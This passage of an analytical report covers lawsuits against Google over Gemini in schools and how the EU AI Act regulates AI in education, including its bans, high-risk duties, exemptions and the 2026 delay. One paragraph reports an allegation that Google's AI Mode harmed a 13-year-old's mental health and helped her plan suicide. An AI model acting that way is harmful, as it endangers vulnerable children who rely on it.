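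The design claim looks more promising. Texas law requires proof that a safer alternative design was available. Search without AI summaries is an obvious candidate, and the Los Angeles settings are useful evidence that it was available. The parents would still have to prove that the AI injured their children, and a claim based on lost learning could fail for the same reasons as an educational malpractice suit.

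The privacy question depends largely on who can consent. EPIC, a privacy group, argued in its *Letter to FTC re Google Gemini* (2025) that COPPA requires Google to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before young children start using Gemini. But parents themselves can't sue under COPPA.

An individual case might test the safety claims sooner. On 4 November, one of the firms behind the class action sued Google on behalf of a 13-year-old, as described in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). The lawyers allege that AI Mode, on her school Chromebook, seriously harmed her mental health and helped her plan her suicide. They say she never sought out the chatbot, which appeared in Search one day. A court can more easily decide whether Google is liable for one child's injuries, with a record of her conversations, than assess Gemini's effect on millions of students. If the account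 is true, it also shows that a chatbot turned on by default can harm a child who wasn't looking for one.

### The competition question

In Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), the parents' lawyers accuse Google of using monopoly power to coerce schools, but none of the counts Faisal lists is an antitrust claim. Mills reports in *Google Gemini Schools Opt-Out Now Blocks Search Access* (2026) that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has made a similar accusation.

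In antitrust law, tying means supplying one product only to customers who also take another. To win, a plaintiff generally has to show that the products are separate, that the seller supplies the first only with the second, that it has market power in the first, and that the tie affects a substantial amount of business in the second. With software, courts may also weigh the benefits of integration against the harm to competition.

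Market power is probably the easiest element of a tying claim to prove, since a federal judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. The tying condition is also documented. The main dispute would be whether Search and its AI features are separate products, which depends largely on whether customers want one without the other. New York and Los Angeles had just shown that they wanted Search without the AI features. Google would answer that AI summaries are an improvement to Search, much as spelling correction was, and that customers don't expect to buy a search engine in parts.

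The effect on rivals is less clear. The three members of Congress wrote in their letter that Google was leapfrogging competitors in AI tutoring by "forcing Guided Learning into Google Classroom". That overstates what is known, because Google is rolling out Guided Learning in Classroom only to schools that have already enabled Gemini. Guided Learning in Search is a better example of the forcing they describe. A district that gets a free tutor with its search engine has less reason to pay for another, even a better one. Investigators would need evidence that districts dropped or passed over rival tutors, and they are unlikely to have it before the policy takes effect.

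### What a ruling would settle

By 3 December, two days after the parents sued, Google had defended its tools and said it would review the claims. If the parents won their main demand, Google would have to remove Gemini from its school products, even in districts that want it. An order that only separated Search from AI would restore the choice New York and Los Angeles made in September and let other districts choose differently. That seems the better remedy for the problem Google's policy created, though it would not help parents whose district chose the AI. Neither order would necessarily establish that AI harms learning, since the parents could win on privacy or the lack of a warning.

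A win for Google might settle even less, because the judge could rule that Google did not act with state authority, or that the parents could not prove injury, without deciding whether the tie was fair to schools or lawful under antitrust law. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could still bring a case. Either side could appeal, and the decision, like the one against Adelphi, would not bind courts elsewhere.

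Districts will probably have to choose before any of this happens. Google expects to make the change in early 2027, while the moratoriums run until about September. Unless Google changes its policy or a court suspends it, Los Angeles will have to give up Google Search for students or allow some of the AI it has just switched off. New York might be able to keep Search in its high schools, if Google's settings allow different rules for different age groups. ABC News reports that schools are already considering other search engines.

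## The EU AI Act's rules for education

American courts have to judge Google's school products by laws on product defects, privacy and deceptive trade practices written for other purposes. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has rules specifically for education. It bans a few practices, imposes extensive duties on a list of high-risk uses, and requires that people using some other systems, such as chatbots, be told they are dealing with AI. It adds no requirements for the remaining systems, though other laws still apply to them. The European Commission (2025) repeats an estimate from the time of the original proposal that this last group would include about 85% of AI systems.

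### The ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. *AI Act*, a European Commission web page summarising the law, lists this as one of nine bans. The ban covers public and private institutions, students of any age, and online and in-person teaching.

Legislators explained the ban in recital 44, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for an EU law. They doubted the science because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also worried that such intrusive systems could lead to unfair treatment because schools and employers have so much power over people. Better software might address the first concern but not the second, because a child couldn't refuse to be monitored even by a perfectly accurate boredom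 detector.

The ban on inferring students' emotions applies only to systems that use biometric data, which come from a person's body or physical behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count facial expressions, posture and typing rhythm as biometric, but not the content of typed text. A school therefore can't use a webcam to detect boredom, but a chatbot tutor is allowed to infer from a typed message that a student is upset. Inferring the same thing from the student's tone of voice would probably be illegal. This distinction makes sense as protection against intrusion, because students choose what to type. It does less to protect them from unreliable inferences, since software can misread text too.

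### Four high-risk uses

The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, has four entries for education. They cover AI systems intended to:

- determine admission, or assign people to institutions or programmes
- evaluate learning outcomes, for example by marking exams
- assess the level of education that someone should receive or can have access to, for example by recommending a beginner or advanced class
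- monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during tests.

*Recital 56*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the reasons. It states that AI can improve digital education and help people learn skills such as critical thinking. But these systems may also determine the course of a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living. Badly designed systems can be intrusive, violate the right to education, and perpetuate discrimination against women, disabled people and ethnic minorities, among others.

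All four uses involve sorting, grading or policing students, and none concerns how well a system teaches. This focus fits the recital's emphasis on careers and livelihoods. An AI tutor that taught maths badly for years could also damage a child's prospects, but the harm would be gradual and hard to trace.

The EU's limited powers over education also help explain the list. As the European Commission notes, the Act rests on the EU's power to harmonise rules for its single market. Member states remain responsible for what schools teach and for organising education. The Act therefore resembles product safety law and places most duties on the company that puts the product on the market.

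### What providers and schools must do

Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) lists the provider's main duties, which include risk management, data governance, technical documentation and registration in a public EU database. The table shows these alongside the duties of the deployer, usually the school or university.

| | Provider | Deployer |
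|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse and to under-18s | Monitor the system, and stop using it and report if it poses a serious risk |
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check them for bias | Ensure that any data it controls and enters are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Documentation | Keep a technical file and write instructions for use | Follow the instructions, and keep the system's logs for at least six months |
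| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, overrule and stop it | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
| Accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level and state it in the instructions | Take the stated limits into account |
| Openness | Register the system | Tell students when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them |

Under the Act, a provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. With this information, VU Amsterdam, which had to rely on Proctorio's assurances, would have had a much better basis for deciding whether to use the software, and Robin Pocornie would have had more evidence for her complaint.

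In education, public bodies and private bodies that provide public services must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The recitals give education as an example of a public service, so many private schools and universities probably have to do an assessment too. The vendor doesn't have to do one, but a school may rely on an assessment that the vendor has already done.

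The assessment must describe how and how often the school will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The school then sends the results to the authority that enforces the Act, but doesn't need its approval. Where data protection law already requires an assessment of risks to personal data, this assessment supplements it.

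A school could base much of its assessment on a stakeholder table like the one for the reading tool. The recitals suggest involving representatives of the people affected, but the Act doesn't require it, so a head teacher could write the assessment without consulting any pupils.

Students also have a right to an explanation of some decisions that schools base on a high-risk system's output. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a student considers harmful to her health, safety or rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This doesn't entitle her to the code, the training data or a new decision. But a school would find it hard to satisfactorily explain a grade that depended mainly on how its earlier students had done, which might discourage schools from using such a system.

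### Minor tasks and profiling

A provider can exempt a system on the list if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption is meant for systems that don't materially influence the decision. In the European Commission's examples, software that files applications by the level of study applied for can be exempt, but software that labels information "useful" or "less useful", or scores it, does more than a narrow procedural task.

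The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance, behaviour or reliability. Predicting that a child will struggle with reading is one example. Even if the prediction is only one input to the teacher's decision, it can change how the teacher sees the child, so legislators had good reason not to treat it as clerical work. Most software on the education list evaluates students in some way, so the exemption mainly covers file handling and checks on teachers' work.

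A provider also can't take a system off the list by having a teacher approve its output. The Act is stricter here than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which usually stops applying when a person makes the real decision.

The draft seems wrong to exempt one of its examples, AI software that analyses a student's typing and mouse movements to confirm or dismiss a human invigilator's suspicion of cheating. The draft's reason is that the software improves a completed human activity, but a suspicion is hardly a completed assessment. The software also evaluates an individual student's behaviour, which looks like profiling.

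### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 16 June, the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), postponed the duties for all four education uses to 2 December 2027.

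Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities, probably including those for many state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. A private university could therefore keep using an old exam monitor indefinitely without the new duties applying.

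Some rules already apply to schools:

- The ban on inferring emotions has applied since February 2025. A newer ban, on AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.
- Schools and providers must support their staff in learning about AI. The amendment weakened this duty, which had previously required them to ensure that staff knew enough.
- Transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*. For example, a chatbot must make clear that it isn't human.

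The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. The Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Deployers and other providers may now do so where strictly necessary, with safeguards such as access limits and prompt deletion. A university in VU's position would have a clearer legal basis for comparing login failures by ethnicity. But Orrick points out that the amendment doesn't oblige anyone to run such a test.

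### How the Act would classify the systems

The guidelines on classification are still a draft, and the consultation on them was open until 23 July 2026. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Several of the systems described earlier were used outside the EU, so the table shows how the Act would probably treat similar systems in the EU.

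| System | Probable status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Grading formula | Doubtful | Whether the formula counts as AI |
| Dropout score | Doubtful, probably outside | Whether the score decides which education a student gets |
| Exam monitoring | Covered | – |
| Essay detector | Probably outside | Whether students write under supervision |
| Chatbot feedback | Outside | Whether it affects a grade |
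| General chatbot as a tutor | Usually outside | How the provider presents it and what the school does with it |

England's grading formula would fall under "evaluating learning outcomes" if it counted as AI, but it is unclear whether it does. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, and the recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Ofqual's officials wrote the formula, though it used national predictions calculated from past results. The draft guidelines suggest a broader reading, because they treat a tool that averages a student's marks as AI and then exempt it as a narrow procedural task. Ofqual's formula wouldn't qualify for that exemption, because it did much more than add up a student's own marks. It would be odd if officials could avoid the Act by writing a formula by hand when a trained model that gave students the same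 wrong grades would be covered.

Wisconsin's dropout score came from a trained model, so it would count as AI, but predicting dropout isn't one of the four listed uses. The draft leaves out software that tracks students' progress and gives teachers insights, which is close to how Wisconsin described its system. The score did profile students, but profiling only prevents a listed system from being exempt and doesn't add a system to the list. If a school used such a score to decide who entered a remedial programme, the score would probably be covered as a way of assessing the appropriate level of education. The reading tool would be covered for a similar reason, since it places children in a faster or slower group.

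Exam monitoring is the clearest case. The draft exempts identity verification, but its example assumes that a human invigilator decides whether the student can continue. VU's software could lock students out, so the exemption may not cover its face check at the start of an exam. The draft also treats connected components as a single system if together they influence a decision. The Act bans software that infers nervousness from a student's face, but the Commission's separate guidelines on the bans allow eye tracking that only checks where a student is looking.

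The Act's rule on detecting cheating probably doesn't cover essay detectors, because it applies to cheating "during tests". The draft excludes checks on homework and essays, which students do unsupervised. Its example is plagiarism software, but the same reasoning applies to AI-writing detectors. A detector used on essays written in a supervised exam would probably be covered. Excluding other essays follows the Act's wording better than its purpose, since a false accusation over an essay can affect a student's education as much as one over an exam. Orion Newby, for example, would have had no right under the Act to an explanation of his Turnitin score.

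Another part of the Act may eventually help identify essays written by AI. Providers of AI that generates text must label its output with a mark that software can detect, and providers of systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A reliable mark would be better evidence than a score based on writing style. But a student might be able to remove the mark by rewriting the text, and a missing mark wouldn't prove that the student wrote the essay.

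The draft treats chatbot feedback as high-risk only when it is part of summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, and not when it is part of formative assessment, which helps students improve. Formative comments that vary with a student's race would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, although equality law still applies. The rules would cover the chatbot if it also produced end-of-unit reports that teachers used for grades. They also cover software that recommends the level of support for a child with special needs, so they might cover a tool for drafting special education plans.

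A court might not accept this distinction. The Act's entry on learning outcomes includes cases where the outcomes "are used to steer the learning process". An adaptive tutor that assesses a student's answers and then picks her next lesson seems to fit those words, but the Commission's draft excludes adaptive learning systems in general. The Commission's reading sensibly keeps ordinary exercises outside the rules, but it leaves the phrase about steering with little effect.

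A student's voluntary use of a general chatbot at home is clearly outside the list of high-risk uses, and so is a tutor that only gives hints and feedback. But if a company markets its chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as intended for those uses too. DLA Piper (2026) notes that an exclusion in the terms of service may not be enough. If a company tells teachers its chatbot can mark exams, the rules still apply even if its terms forbid that use.

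If the provider has properly excluded grading from the chatbot's intended uses and a school sets it up to grade exams anyway, the school may have changed the system's intended purpose. It could then legally become the provider and take on all the provider's duties. Few schools could produce a technical file for someone else's language model, so it is more practical for them not to use the chatbot this way.

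### What a compliant system could still get wrong

The reading tool could still send capable readers in group A to the slower group two and a half times as often as those in group B, even if its vendor and the school did everything the Act requires. The vendor would use representative data, check for bias and report the tool's error rates, and a trained teacher could overrule any placement.

The Act doesn't say whether that is acceptable. It requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but doesn't specify whether error rates or the reliability of flags should be equal across groups. It also sets no minimum accuracy, so the vendor is the first to judge what is "appropriate". This flexibility is reasonable in a law that also covers border control and job applications, but it leaves the vendor and the school to choose between the two groups.

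More importantly, the Act does not require anyone to show that being placed in the slower group helps children. Its duties are mainly about preventing harm, so a useless system can comply if it is accurate and well documented. The impact assessment covers what could go wrong, but it does not require the school to consider whether another approach would work better, such as directing money to struggling schools instead of scoring their students, or whether seven-year-olds should be sorted at all.

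The Act has even fewer rules for tutors outside its high-risk list. It doesn't favour hints over answers or specify whether a chatbot should comfort a student. Legislators were probably right not to settle these questions for 27 countries, but schools shouldn't take "not high-risk" to mean that the Commission has found a tutor good for learning.

### Self-assessment, cost and delay

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, and they have a financial interest in concluding that their product performs only minor tasks. In 2023, more than a hundred civil society groups called the exemption a dangerous loophole. For the education uses, providers also check their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

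Inspecting every school product before sale would be slow and expensive, and the exemption does have safeguards. The vendor must document its reasoning and register the exempted system, and authorities can reclassify the system and impose fines. But these safeguards depend on someone checking, and the amendment reduced the information that vendors must register about exempted systems. Authorities can demand the full assessment, but the Act gives parents no similar right. Publishing a summary of the vendor's reasons would take little extra work, since the vendor already has to write them down.

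Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that full compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A vendor selling to 500 schools could recover the higher figure by charging each about €81, while a university building a tool only for its own students would bear the whole cost. The rules could therefore favour large vendors, although the Act offers smaller companies simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. The estimate doesn't show what schools would spend on training, oversight and impact assessments.

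The best argument for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management. The Commission's draft guidelines were late too. Without standards or guidelines, a small vendor might have spent a lot of money on the wrong measures.

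Critics, including the civil liberties network European Digital Rights, saw the wider package of changes as a rollback of protections. The delay means students will wait 16 more months for the right to an explanation and the new duties on accuracy and oversight. Missing standards are a good reason to postpone the more technical duties, but a much weaker reason to postpone the duty to tell students that a high-risk system is used in decisions about them.

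The exemption for older systems adds to the problem by giving vendors a reason to put off improvements. A vendor that launches a product in November 2027 and avoids substantial changes can sell it to private institutions without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. Schools and universities can partly prevent this by writing the Act's main requirements into their contracts now, starting with error rates for different groups of students.
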